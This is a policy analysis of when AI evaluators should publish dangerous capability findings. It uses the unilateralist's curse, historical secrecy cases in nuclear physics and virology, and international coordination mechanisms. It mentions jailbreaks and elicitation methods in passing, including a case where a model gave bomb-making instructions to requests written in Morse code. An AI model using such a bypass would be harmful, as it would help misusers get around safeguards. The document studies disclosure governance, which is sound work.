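A developer can reveal its progress by warning about a dangerous capability, even if it publishes no score. Ding models a laboratory that can prove it has found such a capability and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning lets defenders reduce the danger. But a rival knows that advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often, so it may take the warning as evidence of the laboratory's progress and speed up its own research.

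Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that the rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks this laboratory is at least 50% likely to be advanced. Suppose also that if the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 units and a less advanced one loses 1 unit. Because advanced laboratories would lose more, in equilibrium they issue warnings only two-thirds as often as the others. A laboratory that issues a warning then has exactly a 50% chance of being advanced, and the rival speeds up only some of the time.

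With these numbers, if a warning is worth 1 unit to the laboratory before subtracting its drawbacks, the rival speeds up after 25% of warnings. If a government reward raises that value to 2 units, there are twice as many warnings and the rival speeds up after 50% of them, so it speeds up four times as often. An observer who checked only whether the warnings were true, or how advanced the issuing laboratories were, would notice no change.

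An independent evaluator that published every such finding would provoke more competition than a laboratory that chose when to disclose. Because the rival would know that advanced laboratories could no longer hide, it would put the chance at 60% and always speed up. The result could still be safer overall, because defenders would also receive every warning. Ding finds that warnings a laboratory gives only to prevent a shared accident always lower the expected risk, even after allowing for the rival's response. Adding a confidential channel can also make the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

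Some evidence suggests that developers respond to news of this kind. OpenAI has said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding's model assumes that a warning reveals nothing directly about performance. Anthropic's announcement and the British results both included scores, so in that case rivals had little left to infer.

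### Whether companies act on published findings

The case for publishing scores also depends on how developers respond. For the Belfer Center's study, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such responses. They identified 1,120 findings about advanced models in the 449 outside reports they collected, and classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies.

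Of the 211 adverse findings that Casper and colleagues studied, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response by the company. A response counted only if the company took a concrete step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

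The true response rate is probably higher than 14%, because companies may fix problems quietly or without giving credit. Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would count only if the company had publicly linked them to an evaluation. The study also can't show whether the 25 documented responses would have happened if the evaluators had reported privately, since it examined only published reports.

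Even so, the figures weaken the claim that publication reliably shames developers into acting. An evaluator that expects publication to prompt a repair should allow for the possibility that it won't. This matters most for jailbreaks and elicitation methods, because publishing them without a repair helps attackers immediately. The benefit of publishing a score depends less on the developer, since defenders and customers can act on it themselves. For example, CyberScoop reported that when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned about AI-assisted hacking in June, its agencies told organisations to deal with old systems, slow patching and weak access controls, which they could do without knowing how anyone had tested a model.

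### Which parts of a finding the curse applies to

The curse matters little for headline scores on models that are already available, because publishing the scores probably does more good than harm on average. The greater danger is that someone with an interest in secrecy will block their publication.

Scores for unreleased models are harder to judge. Publishing them could intensify a close race, and evaluators have no reliable way to measure how decisive that race is. Honest estimates of the value of publishing may therefore differ widely, and the curse does the most damage when they do. However, usually only a few evaluators have such scores, and most of them need the developer's permission to publish. The developer may also announce the capability, as Anthropic did.

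Test materials are much safer to publish once the danger has passed, as with the patched flaws in ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues similarly released test software and data based on past attacks on financial programs. But two evaluators could easily disagree about whether enough users have installed a patch.

The curse applies most clearly to elicitation methods that work on open-weight models, such as evaluator A's prompts. Neither the Mythos nor the K3 evaluation provides direct evidence of how much harm publishing such a method would do, because the institutes released results and kept their most sensitive methods private. The case for restraint here depends on the argument about irreversible mistakes rather than on past disasters.

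Dangerous outputs can do the most harm, but well-meaning evaluators are less likely to misjudge the worst of them. Almost any evaluator would know not to publish a complete procedure for making a pathogen more dangerous. Partial outputs, such as a correction to one step of a procedure, are more likely to be published by mistake, because an evaluator may not know which other steps a misuser has already solved.

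## What happened when scientists in several countries tried to hold back findings

Physicists and virologists have also had to decide whether to share findings that might help someone cause mass death. Their attempts to agree to hold back such findings are the closest thing to a test of whether deference works between countries.

### The appeal for silence on fission, 1939

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933, learned in January 1939, soon after moving to New York, that fission had been discovered.

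In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Only two groups were then testing whether fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi and Szilard were among those working on it at Columbia University, and Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) led a team in Paris. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold such results, and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his fission work but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

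The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to delay the papers. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of vote, and it worked here among three people who could talk face to face.

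On 31 March Szilard's circle tried to extend the arrangement to other countries. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was clear that doing so would cause no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support and expected the journal *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted both that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that secrecy would work. A group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

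Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. This was a misunderstanding, since the Washington group had seen a few delayed neutrons, which can't sustain a chain reaction by themselves. Szilard explained this the next day, and Joliot answered that he would publish anyway.

Weart describes several motives for the refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team feared that rivals would publish first, making it harder for the team to raise money for nuclear power research. The team thought a bomb was many years away, if possible at all, and that private copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. It also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as it knew, by two refugees. A letter from Fermi or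 Bohr might have been more persuasive.

On 19 April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he supported an agreement to withhold findings in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. Any one laboratory could then prevent the agreement by refusing to join. If ten laboratories each had an independent 95% chance of joining, the chance that all ten would join would be about 60%. A laboratory that expects the agreement to fail has a reason to publish first, which makes failure more likely.

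On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction seem only barely possible, so the team least willing to wait also had the estimate that made a chain reaction look most likely. According to Weart, the French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. The Columbia group had already given up on withholding its papers and asked the *Physical Review* to print them.

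It is harder to say whether the French publication did more harm than good. It alerted Britain as well as Germany, and Germany never built a bomb. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises its study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The French figures made a bomb look practical, but the idea was already familiar. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, call it common knowledge in 1939, although nuclear physicists thought it too distant to examine carefully.

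### How American journals came to withhold papers, 1940

Szilard told Joliot in July 1939 that it might still be possible to halt the most dangerous publications later, as "a sort of second line of defense". After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists mostly continued. The US government's uranium committee would not impose secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

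Szilard began with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* to delay his paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and abandoned it for deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

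The silence also misled allies. French physicists who escaped to England were committed to deuterium too, and the British followed their lead and considered carbon an unlikely choice. Similarly, an evaluator that withholds a method from everyone leaves its allies to repeat mistakes it could have corrected.

Asking authors one at a time also left gaps. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium. Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, but Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, two physicists at Berkeley, described the first and most essential step of the same process. They hadn't connected their work with fission, so they didn't know there was a decision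 to make. In the model of the curse, by contrast, an evaluator publishes because it has considered the danger and underestimated it.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a more reliable method. He chaired a subcommittee linked to the National Academy of Sciences, and in June he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. The editors agreed. The subcommittee circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the subcommittee controlled what American journals published on fission, without government involvement.

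The earlier scheme had a similar bottleneck in the journals, but nobody used it to stop an unwilling author. Joliot's April paper appeared in *Nature*, one of the journals that Szilard's British allies expected to cooperate. Breit's plan gave the decision to a committee, protected authors' claims to be first, and needed the consent of editors in only one country. It also began as German troops were defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The success of Breit's plan is good evidence that a bottleneck is valuable, but weak evidence that deference works between countries, since the warring countries had their own reasons for secrecy.

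Some general methods had already been published. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian David Holloway describes a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, on calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction. Peierls wondered whether he should publish it, then did. He and Otto Frisch later used the method to show that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons, and their memorandum started the work that led Britain to pursue a bomb. Two Soviet physicists used the same paper to calculate a figure of 10 kilograms. Elicitation methods are similarly hard to judge, because their danger depends on what someone applies them to next.

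### What the missing papers told Flerov

*Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) states that papers on atomic topics disappeared from scientific journals from the end of 1940. According to a New York Review of Books review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals were carrying no new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to restart its own research.

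A rough calculation shows why silence can reveal so much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret project. Suppose also that papers would disappear 90% of the time if it had one, and 10% of the time for some other reason if it didn't. Once the papers disappear, the chance of a secret project is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The silence has more than tripled the reader's estimate, although nobody has leaked anything.

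Flerov's inference may not have changed Soviet policy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. A spy had already sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 that concluded a bomb was feasible, but officials had not acted on it. Holloway thinks that they were preoccupied with the German advance and that the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered new research in September 1942, after intelligence about German work had also arrived.

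Flerov could infer from the missing papers only that a project existed, and they taught him nothing about carbon or plutonium. Secrecy can therefore protect a method while revealing that there is something to protect, which matters most when the existence of a capability is itself sensitive.

If an AI evaluator publishes scores for every new model and then skips one, readers may likewise infer that it found something dangerous. The evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance what it will publish. If it always publishes a score and never publishes its elicitation methods, readers can't infer how dangerous a particular method is from its absence.

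### Bird flu that spreads through the air, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately made altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's submitted one to *Nature*. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in September, so the dispute over publication was mostly about the methods and the exact mutations.

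The US government, which had helped fund both projects, sought advice from its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not enforce this, but both journals held the papers while the government looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a pause in this kind of research that was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

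In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu specialists. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. Participants thought the complete results would help countries watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and that nobody could quickly build a workable system for sharing the redacted parts.

Fouchier and Kawaoka now had conflicting advice from two bodies, each of which could reasonably claim to be the right one to consult. Requiring scientists to defer doesn't settle whether to publish if they can choose whom to defer to. If they follow whichever body is more in favor of publication, the unilateralist's curse recurs among institutions instead of individuals.

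The US board met again in March to consider revised papers and new information about their risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. If the board had required unanimity, any one of those six members could have blocked Fouchier's paper.

The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised paper abroad, under rules meant to stop the spread of weapons technology. Fouchier objected and at first said he would send it without one, but he applied and received the licence in April. Kawaoka, who worked in the United States, faced no such demand. *Nature* published his paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's about seven weeks later.

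Fouchier's paper needed approval from a journal and the Dutch government, and the practical support of the US board. If three bodies each had an independent 16% chance of wrongly blocking a beneficial paper, the chance that at least one would block it is about 40%. Adding national controls to an international process can replace the unilateralist's curse with the veto problem.

Restraint held for several months because only two teams had the results, and both relied on public funding and wanted to publish in leading journals. It delayed publication, led to revisions of the papers and allowed a pause for debate, but it did not keep the findings secret for good. No known attack or outbreak has drawn on either paper. That doesn't prove the six dissenters wrong, because the disaster they feared was unlikely in any given year.

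### Horsepox and the search for a willing journal

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reported that a single team, David Evans's group at the University of Alberta, synthesized horsepox in 2016 with funding from Tonix, a drug company. The team wanted to show that the synthesis was possible and, in the longer term, to help develop a safer smallpox vaccine. According to Berger (2024), the work cost only $100,000 and took six months. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and only two laboratories officially hold the virus, so a way to build its relatives could help someone get around the controls on access to it.

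*Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) describes how the horsepox synthesis passed through reviews designed for other dangers. The university's biosafety officers approved the work, but such reviews traditionally protect laboratory staff and neighbours from infection, whereas the greatest risk here came from the information in the paper reporting the synthesis. Evans sat on a WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but his team didn't ask the committee for approval, and it heard about the experiment only after the team had finished. Inglesby also reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have shared its own horsepox strain, which could have made the synthesis unnecessary.

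Several scientists and public health experts wrote to the publisher of *PLOS ONE* to ask it not to publish the paper. The publisher's committee for such cases, made up of editors and outside experts, unanimously supported publication. It concluded that the study used known methods and that its benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed its risks. The paper appeared in January 2018.

Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* disputes both parts of that judgement. The horsepox genome has about 212,000 base pairs, compared with about 7,500 bases for polio, and the team had to overcome new obstacles to assemble it. The United States already had a safer smallpox vaccine and little interest in paying for another. By contrast, *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* argues that the experiment demonstrated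 a capability scientists already assumed they had, and that no policy could remove it. These experts all wanted to prevent a smallpox attack, but they disagreed widely about how much the paper would help an attacker.

According to Pandora Report, other journals had rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it, "at least in part" over biosecurity. Pandora Report doesn't name the journals or reproduce their letters, so we can't tell how many refused mainly for that reason and how many simply found the paper unsuitable.

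Inglesby explains that such refusals offer little protection because even if several journals reject a paper over its risks, the authors need only one to accept it. The arithmetic is the same as for evaluators. If each journal independently had a 16% chance of wrongly accepting a paper with V* = −1, the chance that at least one of four journals would accept it would be 50%. Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) argues that journals are geared towards publication and often understand too little about security. If that raised each journal's chance of wrongly accepting the paper to 30%, the chance that at least one of the four would accept it would be 76%. Editors could reduce the risk by telling one another when they reject a paper on security grounds.

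Lewis asked whether the horsepox work was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The publication fits well if other journals did refuse it over biosecurity concerns. The experiment fits less well. A company with a commercial interest paid for it, and other laboratories may not have attempted it because they lacked the money or saw no reason to. Their inaction would count as restraint only if they had considered the project and thought it too dangerous.

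The objections seemed to have little effect on Tonix, which announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

### When restraint held and when it failed

The table separates the two fission attempts because they had such different results.

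| Episode | Who could publish | Shared purpose | Bottleneck | What silence or dispute revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two leading groups, with others close behind | Fear of Nazi Germany, weakened by rivalry | Journals, but authors kept the final say | Little, because the silence lasted only weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Physicists across the United States | Strong, as France fell | One committee reviewing papers for American journals | That a secret project probably existed |
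| Bird flu | Two teams | Agreement on preventing a pandemic, but not on how | Two journals, public funders and an export licence | That air-borne spread was possible, which was already public |
| Horsepox | One team | Agreement on preventing smallpox, plus a commercial interest | None, because one willing journal was enough | Nothing, because the paper came out in full |

Having only a few actors wasn't enough to make restraint work. The 1939 pact failed even though only two groups had the crucial result, while Breit's committee later restrained physicists across a whole country. Restraint also didn't require everyone to agree about the danger. Fermi and Bohr both doubted that a bomb was near but still agreed to wait. They knew and trusted the people asking, whereas Joliot received a cable asking him to join a scheme without knowing how much support it had.

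Rewards also affected whether scientists withheld findings. The 1939 plan and Breit's committee both offered scientists a dated record of their discoveries. Szilard also suggested extra pay for young physicists, who could lose their careers over an unpublished paper. By contrast, the horsepox researchers had nothing obvious to gain by withholding their methods.

The bottleneck seems to have made the greatest difference, but these are only a few cases and they differ in many ways at once. War helped Breit, for example, and might have led scientists to withhold their findings even without his committee.

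### Evaluators who don't need a journal

An AI evaluator can publish a finding on its own website within minutes, without needing an editor to accept it or an outside committee to see it first. Szilard, Breit and the US biosecurity board all used the time between a paper's submission and its printing. Evaluators have no such delay unless they create one, for instance by agreeing on a waiting period before any of them has results.

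Physicists in 1940 also needed journals to establish who had made a discovery, but an evaluator can get that credit from a blog post and the press coverage that follows. A trusted body could keep a dated, sealed copy of a withheld finding, much as the *Physical Review* did with Szilard's paper, so that the evaluator could later prove it was first. This would work only for evaluators that wanted to cooperate, because the body couldn't stop others from publishing on their own websites.

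The tools for testing AI models are also easier to obtain. The French experiment needed a powerful radioactive source and unusual skill, so Szilard could name most of the people he had to persuade. Someone testing an open-weight model needs only a copy of it and enough computing power. Nobody has a list of these people, so a pact that requires all of them to join, as Joliot wanted, can't begin.

A dangerous AI finding may also take far less work to misuse than the discovery that fission releases neutrons. That discovery wasn't enough on its own to build a bomb. According to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet nuclear project in 1951, many of them mining or looking for uranium. A prompt that unlocks hazardous help from a downloaded model works as soon as someone copies it, although the user may still need materials and laboratory skill.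 Secrecy about fission gave governments time to at least watch for mines and factories, but evaluators who publish such a prompt can't count on any similar warning.

The closest modern counterpart to Breit's committee is a developer's control over access to an unreleased model, since outside testers need the developer's permission to use it. But the developer is a company with rivals and customers, while Breit's committee consisted of physicists judging other physicists' work. The developer also loses this control when it releases the model's weights. Evaluators are then in a position more like that of the horsepox researchers, except that they don't need even one journal willing to publish their findings.

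## What today's institutions could enforce across borders

An evaluator that publishes on its own website doesn't need an editor's approval, but it still has to obey the law where it works. But relying on national law only moves the curse to the level of countries, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing reflective particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and lowers the temperature for everyone.

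### When each country decides for its own evaluators

Suppose thirty evaluators, three in each of ten countries, hold a finding with V* = −1. If each is free to publish, at least one almost certainly will. If each government instead makes one binding decision for its evaluators, and judges the finding as accurately as a single evaluator would, the chance of publication falls to 82%.

The chance is lower still if governments only give permission, so that an evaluator must also want to publish. At least one of a country's three evaluators wants to publish 40% of the time, and its government wrongly permits it 16% of the time. Both happen in about 6.4% of cases, so the chance that the finding comes out in at least one of the ten countries is

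1 − (1 − 0.064)^10 ≈ 0.48

A country with no rule permits everything. If one of the ten has no rule, the chance of publication rises from 48% to 67%.

If publication required votes from six of ten governments, they would wrongly release the finding only 0.2% of the time. National laws reduce this risk a little, but deciding together reduces it far more. National laws can also delay useful work, as when Dutch export controls held up a bird flu paper that an American advisory board had already supported.

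### What the Network's members have agreed

Governments that wanted to decide together could start with the Network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The new name drops the word "safety" and reflects a narrower focus on the science of measurement. Britain became the Network's coordinator, which involves helping to shape its scientific work but carries no stated power over the other members.

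Commitments to share information within the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have always been loose. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the founding Seoul Statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms for working together. The statement listed things that collaboration "may include", such as sharing information and developing tests jointly. In the network's mission statement, members planned to share their most relevant research results "as appropriate". According to Thurnherr, they made a similarly qualified commitment to share the results of domestic evaluations. Each member therefore decides for itself what is appropriate to share.

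UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, reports that members had agreed that evaluators should describe their methods and choices so that others can, in principle, repeat the work. Members had not settled what to share and what to withhold. They recognised that openness about methods could help people reproduce a dangerous capability, and that this risk is less of a concern for tests of harmless abilities.

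In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide is for third-party evaluators that run existing tests with automatic scoring. It doesn't cover attempts to break through safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, or tests of AI agents such as "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network. It therefore leaves out much of the work most likely to produce a dangerous finding. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's members intend to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

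The July guide covers elicitation. The guide says an evaluator should normally use 70% to 80% of the test questions to improve its prompts and settings, and save the rest for the final score. The evaluator should record each change, the reason for it and its effect, along with any methods it used to try to get past the model's safeguards. These records let others judge whether a score is fair, but for a dangerous capability they would also be full instructions for eliciting it. The guide doesn't explain who should see them, or when. ISED addresses this in its separate advice on what to withhold, but ISED is only one member and its advice doesn't bind the others.

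None of the Network's published rules requires a member to delay publication, warn the others first or obtain their consent. Members can still choose to coordinate, as the British and American institutes did when they published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, but that was an agreement between two governments about one model.

The guide's glossary defines preregistration as agreeing on a study's aims and methods before collecting data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this best practice in AI testing, and its version includes approving a draft report before the evaluator starts setting up the model. A member could also state in the same document which parts of its findings it will publish, which it will send only to other institutes, and how long it will wait. It would then make those choices before an exciting result could influence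 them, and other members could check whether it had kept to them.

### Who is outside the Network, and what members want from it

No Chinese body belongs to the Network, although Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models. Most private evaluators are outside it too. The July guide is meant for them, but they had no vote on it and don't have to follow it. Academics and individuals who download a model and test it at home don't have to follow it either.

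*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would make the decisions, countries newer to the subject would receive some shared resources, and other countries, companies and universities could join as observers and work on particular projects. The Network could then invite a Chinese laboratory or a private evaluator to help write a disclosure rule without giving it every member's secrets. But observers would have little reason to obey a rule they couldn't vote on.

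Even the Network's members may not all want the same thing. CAISI is part of NIST, the US government's standards agency, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. CAISI also wants the Network's technical practices to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Other governments presumably have national aims too, stated or not.

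Such aims could make a government too willing to publish findings about foreign models and too reluctant to publish findings about its own. Suppose a government adds 1 to its estimate of the value of publication when the model is a rival's and subtracts 1 when the model is domestic. It would then publish half of the harmful findings with V* = −1 about the rival's model but only 2% of those about its own. It would withhold 2% of the beneficial findings with V* = +1 about the rival's model and half of those about its own. If other governments did the same, foreign institutes would tend to publish the weaknesses of each country's models while its own institute withheld them.

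### What rivals might still tell one another

Some information is worth sharing even with a competitor. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from several of the Network's institutes, the private evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and leading American developers, as well as from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group was much broader than the Network, but its members took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit their employers.

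The document identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors would benefit from sharing. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange, since neither gains if the other's planes crash. Its examples include standards for managing risk, some ways of verifying claims, and thresholds at which a risk is serious enough to require action.

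Some work on dangerous capabilities also qualifies. A company or country that finds a new model could help criminals around the world may want to tell others so they can reduce the danger. But Song and colleagues say that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive. Under this distinction, evaluator A could warn a Chinese institute that an open-weight model corrects mistakes in a hazardous laboratory procedure, without sharing the prompts.

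Warning people about a flaw can be hard to separate from telling them how to exploit it. One of the document's examples is a model that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, a flaw that came to light only after the model's release. Anyone who reads a warning that mentions Morse code knows how to try it, so a useful warning about such a flaw might have to leave out the most informative detail.

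The document also suggests a way for rivals to test models without fully trusting each other. The evaluator would have no direct access to the model's parameters, and the developer wouldn't know exactly which tests the evaluator ran. This could protect the model from theft and stop the developer from training it to pass the tests. The method would not settle who may publish the results. Song and colleagues cover only technical research, not policy.

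### What each remedy needs in order to work

The remedies described earlier depend, to different degrees, on four conditions: someone can list the evaluators involved, others can see when an evaluator breaks the rule, no one outside the agreement can publish the finding, and the law allows the evaluators to wait.

| Remedy | Can anyone list the members? | Would others notice a breach? | What if an outsider publishes? | Does the law allow the delay? |
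|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined vote | A rough idea of them is enough | No, the vote takes place in private | The restraint achieves nothing further | Usually |
| Actual vote | Yes, within the Network | Yes, if the loser publishes openly | The result no longer matters | Usually, but people can request a government member's records |
| Waiting period | No list needed if each evaluator times its own wait | Only if it has a dated record of the discovery | The rest of the wait is pointless | Usually, especially if it is short |
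| Advance notice | Only the recipients | Yes, the recipients see an unannounced report | Defenders keep their head start | Usually, but notices to an agency may become public records |
| Trusted circle | Yes, by invitation | Open publication yes, a secret leak perhaps not | Recipients keep their head start | Usually, with the same risk for government recipients |
| Single gatekeeper | Yes, if contracts name them | Usually | Its control ends | Usually, under a contract |

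The first condition is easy to meet within the Network and for an unreleased model, because the developer knows whom it has given access. It fails for open-weight models. An imagined vote or a waiting period then has an advantage, because an unknown evaluator can follow either without contacting anyone, but this also means that nobody can check whether the evaluator did.

Evaluators may want credit for a discovery, so it matters whether a breach is visible. Suppose that publishing early is worth 1 unit to an evaluator, and that if caught it would lose access to other members' findings, worth 4 units. It then has a selfish reason to obey only if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. Anyone who publishes under their own name is almost certain to get caught. Someone who quietly gives the prompts to a journalist may not be, especially if ten institutes received the same copy. A person who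 tests downloaded models and wants nothing from the Network faces no penalty even if caught.

Outsiders limit every remedy, but cooperation still helps. If the Network's ten members follow a majority vote but five outsiders with the same finding don't, a finding with V* = −1 is still published 58% of the time, compared with 93% if all fifteen act freely. Unlike a vote, advance notice and a trusted circle also give companies and agencies an early warning, so they may already have prepared if an outsider publishes.

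Bostrom and colleagues doubt that one rule will suit every case. They expect the best norm to combine several, with the choice depending on existing laws and on how well and how easily the agents can communicate. For example, the Network could hold a vote on a class of findings and ask evaluators outside it to imagine how such a vote would go. It could also ask everyone to warn defenders before publishing, since that would help even if the vote failed.

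### When the law limits a delay

A government institute may not be able to promise secrecy. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit over the White House's testing framework relied on this law.

If CAISI promised the Network to keep a dangerous elicitation method secret for two years, a journalist could still request it the following week under the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI could probably refuse on security grounds, although a court might have to decide. It would have a weaker case for withholding a poor safety score that revealed no method, so the Act is more likely to force the release of findings that evaluators have little reason to hide. The Act does not apply to private evaluators such as METR, so a company can use a contract to keep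 their findings from the public even when the findings pose no danger.

Many people who evaluate AI want to limit such contracts. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. It calls on AI companies to let evaluators who work inside them publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a "time-limited redaction process". Companies could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. No law requires companies to accept these demands.

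The letter also asks each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them explain publicly where they disagree. This would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly evaluator, but more people could disclose a dangerous detail. If four organisations held a finding with V* = −1 and each could publish it, at least one would do so half the time. A shared redaction process would add a check by the company, and if the company judged the danger as accurately as each evaluator and independently of them, the harmful detail would get through only 8% of the time.

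The letter doesn't specify how long the process should last or what happens to a passage that is still dangerous when the process ends. For example, prompts for a model that people have already downloaded might still be dangerous then.

### Weitzman's vote on cooling the planet

Many voting rules fall between letting each country act freely and requiring all of them to agree. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) develops one for geoengineering, here meaning the release of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet.

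Most climate policy suffers from free riders, countries that let others pay for cutting emissions. Geoengineering has what Weitzman calls a free-driver problem. Geoengineering might cost only about $8 billion a year, so one determined country with a medium-sized economy could impose its preferred temperature on everyone. Publishing a dangerous finding about AI capabilities costs even less than geoengineering.

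In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred amount of geoengineering. Every unit above that amount harms each of the country's citizens by λ, and every unit below it harms them by 1 − λ. Weitzman assumes that too much is worse than too little, so λ is above one half. If countries act freely, the one that wants the most geoengineering sets the amount for all of them.

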